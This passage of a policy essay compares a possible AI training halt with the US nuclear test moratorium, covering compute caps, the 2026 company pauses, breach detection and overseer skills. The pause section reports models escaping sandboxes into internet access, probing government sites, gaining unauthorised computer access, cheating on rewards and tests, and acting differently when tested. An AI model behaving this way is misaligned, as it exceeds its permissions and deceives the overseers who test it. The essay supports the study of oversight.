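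Changing the cap would also be a political problem. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree. The technical staff would have to persuade two governments that the cap was out of date, perhaps using evidence that only specialists could follow.

### Would progress slow without large experiments?

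The example treats the rate of algorithmic progress as given, but a cap might reduce it. If researchers discover the best methods only by running very large experiments, banning those experiments would slow that progress.

Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and some small tests by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab, who asked whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own software without more chips. They found that the largest advances had taken a lot of computation to develop and confirm, and that researchers had not been able to make them at a small scale and then simply enlarge them.

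A cap would restrict human researchers in a similar way, so the finding probably carries over to some extent. But it concerns methods that people chose while computation was becoming more plentiful every year. Researchers with less computation might have looked for different methods, and a cap would reward anyone who found a way to do more within it.

Other fields give a reason to expect progress to continue. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reviews research on algorithms for older computing problems, such as linear programming, which finds the best way to divide limited resources. Better algorithms in these fields have often had the same effect as doubling the available computation every one or two years, or multiplying it by 1.4 to 2 each year, although some fields have stagnated. Researchers achieved this without giant data centres for experiments. The slow case in the example,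 1.5 times a year, is a doubling about every 20 months.

Another reason for doubt is that, as Epoch AI suggests, most of the gains might come from better training data rather than new algorithms. People can improve data by removing errors, choosing better examples or having an existing model write new ones, and much of this work might continue under a ban on large training runs. They would still have to train models to test whether the data had improved, but perhaps not very large ones.

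The effect would also depend on how high the cap was set. Under a cap of 10^24 operations, researchers could still run experiments a third the size of DeepSeek-V3, and experiments of that size are large by the standards of a few years ago. Scher and colleagues therefore do not rely on the cap to slow research. Their list of approved methods would keep new ones out of all the larger permitted runs, and their research limits would make it illegal to look for many of them. They also worry that approaches other than today's neural networks might need far less computation, so that a cap would hardly affect them.

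A cap alone would probably slow progress without stopping it. A rate of 1.5 to 3 times a year seems a reasonable guess for the first few years, but nobody has tried such a cap, and the table shows how much the difference between those rates matters.

### What the company pauses stopped

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work, mostly in reinforcement learning (RL). In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks in a simulated setting, called an RL environment, and receives rewards for doing well.

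| Pause | What stopped | What went on | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | All changes to the RL environments it used for its main models | Testing and repair of those environments | About a month |
| OpenAI, July and August | RL training of its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and products | Two weeks for most of it, and until 28 August for the largest run |
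| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL environments | Other RL training | Several weeks, with some environments still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests that used AI agents | 11 days |

OpenAI paused some of its research last summer after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or reach the internet, then let them restart one by one under tighter controls, moving safety research to the new controls first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. The largest run restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*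 (2026) said four days later that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The company said meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is some evidence that researchers depend on large runs. But two weeks is too short to show whether they would have found other ways to make progress.

OpenAI's rivals did not pause at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic was still insisting its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it withdrew that promise in February. An overseer who has to follow the whole field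 therefore has almost as much to learn when one company pauses as before.

The September pause was broader and shorter. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, which would mean the pause began on 20 September. But Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) places the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. The company may have paused some work before the rest. It said it expected to "hit pause" again.

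People learned a lot about existing systems during these pauses. In September, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to escape from its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found in its defences and barred internet access before it resumed training. A judgment of the company's containment based on what was known before the pause would have been wrong 11 days later, even though OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models in the meantime.

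Anthropic had a similar experience in the spring. Its staff had been producing RL environments faster than its reviewers could check them, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). During the month-long freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

At about the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. A long halt might similarly free experienced people for oversight, if somebody paid them for the work. These staff knew they would return to their old jobs, though, and by early summer most of their teams had met the conditions for returning.

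The August pause at Anthropic was less helpful to oversight. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests run by an outside organisation, Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models until the testers could adopt stricter precautions. This was sensible, but for a time outsiders could not practise on the newest models, while Anthropic paused only the higher-risk parts of its own RL training.

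## Would a halted AI frontier resemble the nuclear test moratorium?

The company pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and staff expected to return to their old work. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon for 34 years, so the test moratorium is a better guide to how a long AI halt would affect the people who oversee the technology. The nearest AI equivalent would be an enforced cap on training computation combined with limits on research, though even that would match the moratorium closely in some ways and poorly in others.

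| | Nuclear test moratorium | AI halt |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Keep existing weapons working | Stop anyone building new systems, and watch the old ones |
| Substitute for the banned activity | Simulation and experiments without nuclear yield, checked against past tests | Experiments on permitted models |
| Detecting a breach | Seismic and other sensors, often in other countries | Records of chips and inspection of data centres |
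| Practice that people lose | Designing weapons and seeing whether they work | Training the largest models and judging new ones |
| Time to restart | 36 months, officially | Probably months |

### Looking after old weapons and preventing new systems

When nuclear testing stopped, the weapons laboratories kept their main duty of maintaining the country's existing weapons. Garwin (1997), a physicist who advised the US weapons programme for years, writes in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* that nuclear states had always done most of this maintenance without nuclear explosions. He describes a yearly routine in which staff brought back 11 weapons of each type, took them apart and tested the pieces. This routine continued after testing stopped, although designers lost their most demanding check on new ideas.

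An AI halt would change the overseers' main duty. Institutes such as AISI spend much of their time testing new models around their release, and under a halt there would be no new frontier models to test. Governments would mostly want to know whether anyone was training one in secret. Checking for this would be closer to the work of a safeguards inspector looking for undeclared enrichment, or a test-ban monitor looking for explosions. Los Alamos would therefore be the wrong institution to copy for most of the job.

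Stewardship is still a reasonable model for the rest of the job, judging the risks of models that already exist. Evaluators could study one system for ten years, as specialists at Los Alamos have studied ageing warheads, and would probably find faults that nobody has time to look for now. But they would have much less control over what they studied. The government owns and guards all its warheads, so it can replace a faulty part in every one. If an evaluator finds that a published model can help someone attack a hospital's computers, the copies on private machines stay as they are.

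### What takes the place of the banned activity

The 1992 moratorium law allowed up to fifteen more tests to prepare for a permanent ban. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, called the laboratory directors to Washington to make the case for further testing, and invited three physicists who wanted a ban. Gusterson, in his article for the Institute for Advanced Study, reports that all ten attendees he interviewed agreed the meeting went badly for the directors. Late on the second day, one director offered to keep the stockpile reliable without tests if the laboratories got the same resources they had when they were testing. The budget for stockpile stewardship started at $4.5 billion a year and had passed $8 billion by about 2015.

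Nobody has offered AI overseers comparable funding. AISI's £66 million a year is about 1 per cent of that later stewardship budget. The problem is smaller than this gap suggests, because studying existing models costs far less than running the most powerful laser in the world. But the moratorium's success depended on money that an AI halt would not bring by itself.

Stewards also inherited a large archive of past tests. The Hoover Institution counts 1,030 US tests, presumably excluding joint tests with Britain, compared with 715 by Russia and 45 by China. Miller holds that stewardship is valid as long as changes to a weapon stay well within what past tests covered and leave enough margin for error. Stewardship is therefore a weaker substitute for testing in a country with few past tests. The Hoover Institution suggests that very small nuclear tests could be somewhat useful to China, but quotes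 a National Research Council report that found them of limited value to the United States.

The equivalent archive for AI would be the code, training data, test records and intermediate versions of models that developers had produced before the halt. Unlike the nuclear records, which belonged to the government, these belong to companies, which could delete them or refuse to share them. An agreement could require developers to preserve them from the first day. Without that requirement, lost records would be difficult to replace, because training the same models again might be illegal.

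AI overseers would be able to study existing systems more thoroughly than nuclear stewards can. They could run a model thousands of times, push it until it failed, and keep an untouched copy. No steward has been able to do this with a complete warhead, and even before the 1992 moratorium each test destroyed the weapon.

Overseers would find it harder to predict the behavior of AI systems above the cap than weapons scientists find it to predict the behavior of an untested bomb. Weapons scientists can calculate how a particular design should behave from the physics of its materials. No comparable theory predicts what a much larger AI model could do, so overseers would have to extrapolate from smaller models. Gusterson gives an example of how predictions can fail even when the physics is good. According to a 2012 Department of Energy report, experiments at the National Ignition Facility were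 not producing the energy that simulations had predicted. Scientists needed another ten years to achieve ignition, even though they could run new experiments the whole time.

A substitute also has to be used often enough to keep people in practice. An experienced designer told researchers for a 2015 assessment that the laboratories needed about twelve large non-nuclear experiments of one kind each year to support stewardship. They carried out four in fiscal year 2013 and seven in 2014, according to Scheber (2025), in *A Responsive Nuclear Warhead Infrastructure*. Scheber thinks the shortfall persists, and that without enough experiments, new designers may not recognise where their programs are unreliable. He wants the laboratories to develop new warheads, so he has a reason to stress the shortfall. The number of experiments is also a crude measure of judgement. Still, an AI overseer with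 legal permission to experiment on small models could easily run very few experiments once other work seemed more urgent.

### Detecting a breach

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and sensors in other countries can record the vibration. A government that wants to cheat can try to hide a test by setting off the explosion inside a large underground chamber, so that less of the shock reaches the sensors. This is called a decoupled test. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) compares it to a stealth aircraft, which looks smaller on radar than it is. The agency's September experiment in Nevada imitated such a test in a cavity about 300 metres down, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Researchers recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound and chemical traces, among other signals.

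A large training run takes weeks or months, so overseers have much more time to find it than they would a nuclear test. But it sends no signal across a border, so overseers need access to the site or good intelligence. Cheats could hide a run among legal work or split it between sites, much as they could use an underground chamber to hide a nuclear test.

An AI halt would probably become harder to monitor over time, because any algorithmic progress would make a forbidden training run harder to find. Test-ban monitors, by contrast, can improve their instruments while the physics of an explosion stays the same.

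A hidden training run would also give a cheat more than a very small hidden nuclear test would. Garwin argued that a state unable to test could have little confidence in a new design of the most advanced type, and a very small test would add little. A single training run produces the finished system, which its owner can copy. An AI halt would therefore need detection that misses almost nothing of importance, whereas a test ban can work despite some doubt about the smallest explosions.

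Compliance with the test-ban treaty is disputed, even though its ban on any nuclear yield is about as clear as such a rule can be. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, writes that the last six State Department reports on the subject describe covert testing by Russia and China, while the Arms Control Association, which Kimball directs, maintains that no other country is conducting explosive tests. Trump gave other countries' testing as his reason for ordering American tests. Under an AI halt, evidence would be harder to gather and easier to dispute, so governments would probably accuse one another more often, and any of them could use an accusation as grounds for leaving.

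### Would a halt cut researchers off from what they need to study?

Opponents of an AI pause argued in 2023 that it would damage alignment research. People rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so researchers need to build an AI system, watch how it behaves, correct it and try again. A pause would limit them to models no stronger than those that already existed, which at the time meant OpenAI's GPT-4. These critics thought developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, so they expected researchers to learn little more from it.

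As evidence, the critics cited the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and mostly worked on theory. The critics judged that this work had achieved very little and had spread some misleading ideas. They expected the same during a pause, when plausible mistakes would gain acceptance because no experiment could refute them. They also argued that nobody can cleanly separate alignment research from work on capabilities. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful. A ban on improving capabilities might therefore also ban some of the best safety research.

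The historical comparison is the weakest part of this argument, because researchers before 2020 had nothing to study, while researchers under a halt would keep every model that existed when it began. The weapons laboratories learned a good deal about old weapons after 1992, including the cause of an energy discrepancy that designers had worked around for decades. During the company pauses of 2026, staff also found faults in existing systems that they had missed while building new ones.

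The premise about GPT-4 matters less than it did, because a halt today would preserve much stronger models. Some of them have broken into real computers, cheated on tests, or changed their behaviour when they recognised a test. Much about them is still unknown, and a halt would give researchers more time to study them.

But these replies concern existing models, and the critics were mainly worried about future ones. If stronger systems fail in ways that weaker ones do not, ten years of work on the models of 2026 might leave researchers unprepared for the first model after the halt. People who want a halt because they think a much stronger system could be lethal, as Scher and colleagues do, would answer that building such a system to study it is the danger they want to avoid. The two sides could therefore agree on what researchers would be unable to learn and still disagree about the policy.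 Their disagreement depends on how dangerous the next few generations of models are likely to be, and on whether their failures appear first in milder forms that people can safely study.

A strong objection to a halt with research limits is still that safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work. Somebody would have to decide which alignment projects came too close to forbidden work, and some of those decisions would be wrong. Sandia's cancelled flight test in 1998 raised the same problem on a small scale, since outsiders could not tell whether it was a training exercise or a weapons project.

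This argument tends to leave out that AI overseers would lose practice at testing their own expectations. Evaluators can currently check their expectations against each new model, much as weapons designers checked theirs with each nuclear test. According to Gusterson, Livermore found new forms of apprenticeship after testing ended. But in 1995 a senior designer told him that an inexperienced colleague with a computer program was like a drunk driver who is sure of his own judgement. An evaluator trained entirely during an AI halt could know the old models extremely well but have no way to find out how badly she would misjudge a new one.

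### How quickly each could restart

NNSA must maintain "readiness to conduct an underground nuclear explosive test, if required", in wording quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The agency expects its Nevada site to be able to test a weapon from the existing stockpile, with limited instruments, within 36 months of an order. Clinton set a similar target of two to three years in the 1990s. In 2002 an expert panel told Congress this was too slow and the country should be able to test within three months to a year.

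According to CSIS's *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?*, NNSA has not requested separate funding for test readiness since 2010. Scheber reports the agency's position that underground experiments in Nevada without nuclear yield keep the necessary skills in use, and that rebuilding the rest when needed makes more sense than maintaining obsolete equipment. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, wrote in 1997 that the experiments exercised most of the key skills. But John Hopkins, who once directed nuclear testing at Los Alamos, argued in 2017 that much of the equipment was obsolete, sold or scrapped, that the knowledge was nearly gone, and that the laboratories would have to reinvent testing rather than resume it.

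Hecker wrote five years after the last test and Hopkins a quarter-century after it, so both may have been right at the time. They may also have had different kinds of test in mind, since exploding an existing weapon with few instruments takes less skill than running a test that teaches designers something. Scheber, whose paper comes from a think tank that has also published Schneider's case for testing, wants the country to be able to run the harder kind of test within two years.

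Restarts can also fail for reasons that nobody thought to write down. After the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado closed in 1989, the government moved some of its equipment to Los Alamos. The same machines, run by some of the same people, no longer produced acceptable welds. Engineers eventually traced the problem to the difference in altitude. But Miller recalls that in 1974 his group replaced a failed design with a completely new one and had it built and tested in about four months. He attributes the speed to a shared sense of urgency, a working production complex and clear authority. The three-year estimate therefore reflects the capabilities the country has chosen to let lapse as well as the difficulty of testing.

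AI developers could restart much faster. A long halt would set them back more than the company pauses did, since experienced people would leave and the rest would get out of practice at keeping a huge training run going. But developers would still have their code and their chips, which would be running permitted models. A large run takes only months, so even if the first attempts failed, a developer might well have a new frontier model within a year.

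The first model trained after a halt might be much stronger than the last one before it. Critics in 2023 warned that chips would keep improving during a pause. If the computation a pound buys doubles every two and a half years, about the rate they cite for 2006 to 2021, a pound would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year halt. Scher and colleagues propose banning research into better AI chips, which would remove much of this effect if governments could enforce the ban.

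Ritchie draws on research into abandoned technologies to distinguish weak decline from strong decline. In weak decline, people stop using a technology but the equipment, records and skills survive, so they can bring it back quite easily. In strong decline, people have destroyed the equipment or those who understood it have gone. Nuclear testing lies somewhere between the two. An AI halt that left the data centres running would be a weak decline for many years, so overseers would need to be ready to judge new models at short notice, whereas nuclear stewards could expect about three years to prepare for a test.

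### The renewed American debate on testing

The test moratorium has come under more strain since October 2025 than at any time in decades, although the United States has not resumed explosive tests. Trump gave his order on testing to the Department of War, but CSIS pointed out that NNSA is responsible for readiness to test. Within days, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said he expected tests of a weapon's other parts and that "These are not nuclear explosions", according to Defense Daily's *Trump: China, Russia Are Testing*. A senior official has since spoken of readiness for low-yield nuclear tests, which would involve nuclear explosions.

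The budget gives little sign of urgency. Exchange Monitor (2026) reported in April that NNSA's fiscal year 2027 request had no line for nuclear testing. Kimball describes an internal plan to carry out the order before the end of 2028, which would fit the official 36 months almost exactly.

Supporters of testing make two main arguments. Schneider argues that Russia and China already test in secret, which would leave the United States as the only one of the three to keep its word. He and others also doubt that simulation can guarantee the reliability of aged weapons that nobody has tested in their present state. Miller replies to these doubts partly by arguing that the testing programme of 1985 would cost about $1.65 billion a year in today's prices, half of NNSA's current budget for research, testing and engineering, and that the laboratories would lose much of the work that now supports their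 judgements. Scheber suspects that directors who certify each year that no test is needed are influenced by the fear of having to pay for one.

As for the secret tests, former NNSA head Hruby thinks very low-yield explosions would provide some additional information but that stewardship does not need them (American Foreign Service Association, *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*). The experts Losey (2025) interviewed for *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. The United States has conducted 1,030 tests to China's 45, so it probably has the most to lose from a general return to testing. An AI halt would give the leading country a similar advantage and the countries behind it more reason to cheat.

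Some politicians take a middle position. Senator Deb Fischer, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on strategic forces, trusts the laboratories' models but thinks it is always good to be ready to test, according to Defense Daily's *Sen. Fischer Says ‘Listen To The Scientists’*.

Other governments have prepared for the moratorium to end. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023. In November 2026 its envoy in Vienna promised a proportionate response to any American test and thought it "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, as Comănescu reported. Four days later Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and they announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Deep Cuts Commission warns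 in *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) that renewed testing could fatally damage efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

The episode is a warning about how an AI halt might end, because one leader's suspicion of his rivals was enough to put a 33-year-old moratorium in doubt. Preparing for a nuclear test is slow and expensive, which has given opponents more than a year to argue against it. A government could order AI training to restart and have runs under way before opponents had much time to argue.

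### When forgetting weakens both sides

Some supporters of a test ban welcomed the prospect that weapons designers would lose their skills, and people who want an AI halt could hope for something similar. If nobody trained frontier models for twenty years, fewer and fewer people would know how, and the halt would become easier to keep.

Overseers, however, need many of the same skills as potential violators. Brandon Williams said when announcing the September experiment, "It takes nuclear expertise to detect nuclear activities". The weapons laboratories have to assess other countries' arsenals as well as their own, and they can do so because they know how to design weapons. Inspectors who read training code would likewise depend on knowing how to build AI systems. As frontier skills faded, it would become harder for potential violators to build a dangerous system but also for overseers to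 recognise one.

A halt would erode the overseers' expertise more than the violators', because a secret team could keep practicing while the inspectors, who would obey the halt, fell out of practice. The violators would also need to succeed only once.

Garwin's account of the test ban suggests another asymmetry. He expected the ban to stop radically new kinds of weapon and undermine confidence in new advanced ones, but a country starting from nothing could still have built the simplest sort of bomb without a test. If frontier AI development halted, people would similarly lose the most specialised skills first, while tens of thousands of engineers went on using the ordinary ones. Garwin also warned against assuming that newcomers must repeat history. He wrote that it would be ludicrous to judge a country's progress in telecommunications by its production of vacuum tubes, which transistors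 had replaced. A secret AI team in 2046 would likewise start with the computers and published science of 2046.

Existing AI systems would also preserve the skills. When a physicist retires, her colleagues lose her judgement, but a model that can write training code today will still be able to write it in twenty years. A halt that began now therefore could not rely on people forgetting these skills as much as the test moratorium did. Overseers could use the same models to read suspicious code, although they would have to trust systems they were supposed to be watching.

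Overseers have two sensible responses to this conflict. They can rely as much as possible on counting and inspecting chips, which takes little knowledge of how to train a frontier model, and they can keep a small group of their own people practiced in training such models. The weapons laboratories did something like the second. Garwin observed in 1997 that much of the weapons-related part of the National Ignition Facility had more to do with maintaining expertise, and capabilities that would be useful if the test ban collapsed, than with looking after the stockpile. A rival might see a similar AI group as preparation for breaking the agreement. Joint American and Chinese teams would ease that suspicion, but their members would learn from one another, and both countries would end up with more people who could build the forbidden systems.

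### A halt in the simple model

The simple model of competence gives a rough idea of how these losses would combine. The inputs are invented, as before. Suppose that turnover falls to 10 per cent a year, because companies hire fewer people away, and that recruits arrive with a competence of 0.3 instead of 0.8, because nobody outside is training frontier models either. Staff forget 10 per cent a year for lack of practice and learn only 0.05 a year. Methods still improve a little, so 5 per cent of what staff know goes out of date each year. Competence then settles at

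K = (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.05) / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.32

and half of any gap closes in 2.8 years.

| Share of knowledge that goes out of date each year | Settles at | Half-life of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| None, because research limits work completely | 0.40 | 3.5 years |
| 5 per cent | 0.32 | 2.8 years |
| 20 per cent, because methods keep improving quickly | 0.20 | 1.7 years |

An overseer that had good access before the halt, and so started at 0.92, would fall to 0.49 after five years, about where the weapons laboratory in the earlier example eventually settles. Although the halt almost removes obsolescence, the overseer eventually falls below the 0.42 at which an overseer settled when developers cut it off while the field was still moving. That overseer could at least hire people who had learned elsewhere, and a halt would stop most of that learning. Even completely effective research limits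 would not quite make up for this loss.

The table also supports the view that a halt should limit research. If methods kept improving quickly, the overseer's competence would settle at half the level it would reach if methods stopped improving, and in about half the time.

More practice would help more than anything else the overseer controls. If staff learned 0.1 a year instead of 0.05, their competence would settle at 0.52. To stay at 0.92, they would have to learn 0.2 a year, four times the assumed amount. A secret team that trained models regularly would already be getting more practice. If its members forgot nothing and learned 0.1 a year, with the other values unchanged, the team's competence would settle at about 0.87, far above that of the inspectors meant to catch it.

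Different inputs would change all these figures. The model also treats competence as a single quantity, although a chip inspector could do well in a halt while a code reviewer fell behind. The result for recruits is probably the most reliable, because it assumes only that most people now learn frontier skills at the companies. If so, overseers would have to train their own successors. Under the MIRI draft, the obvious way would be for some overseers to carry out permitted runs themselves, as well as approving other people's.
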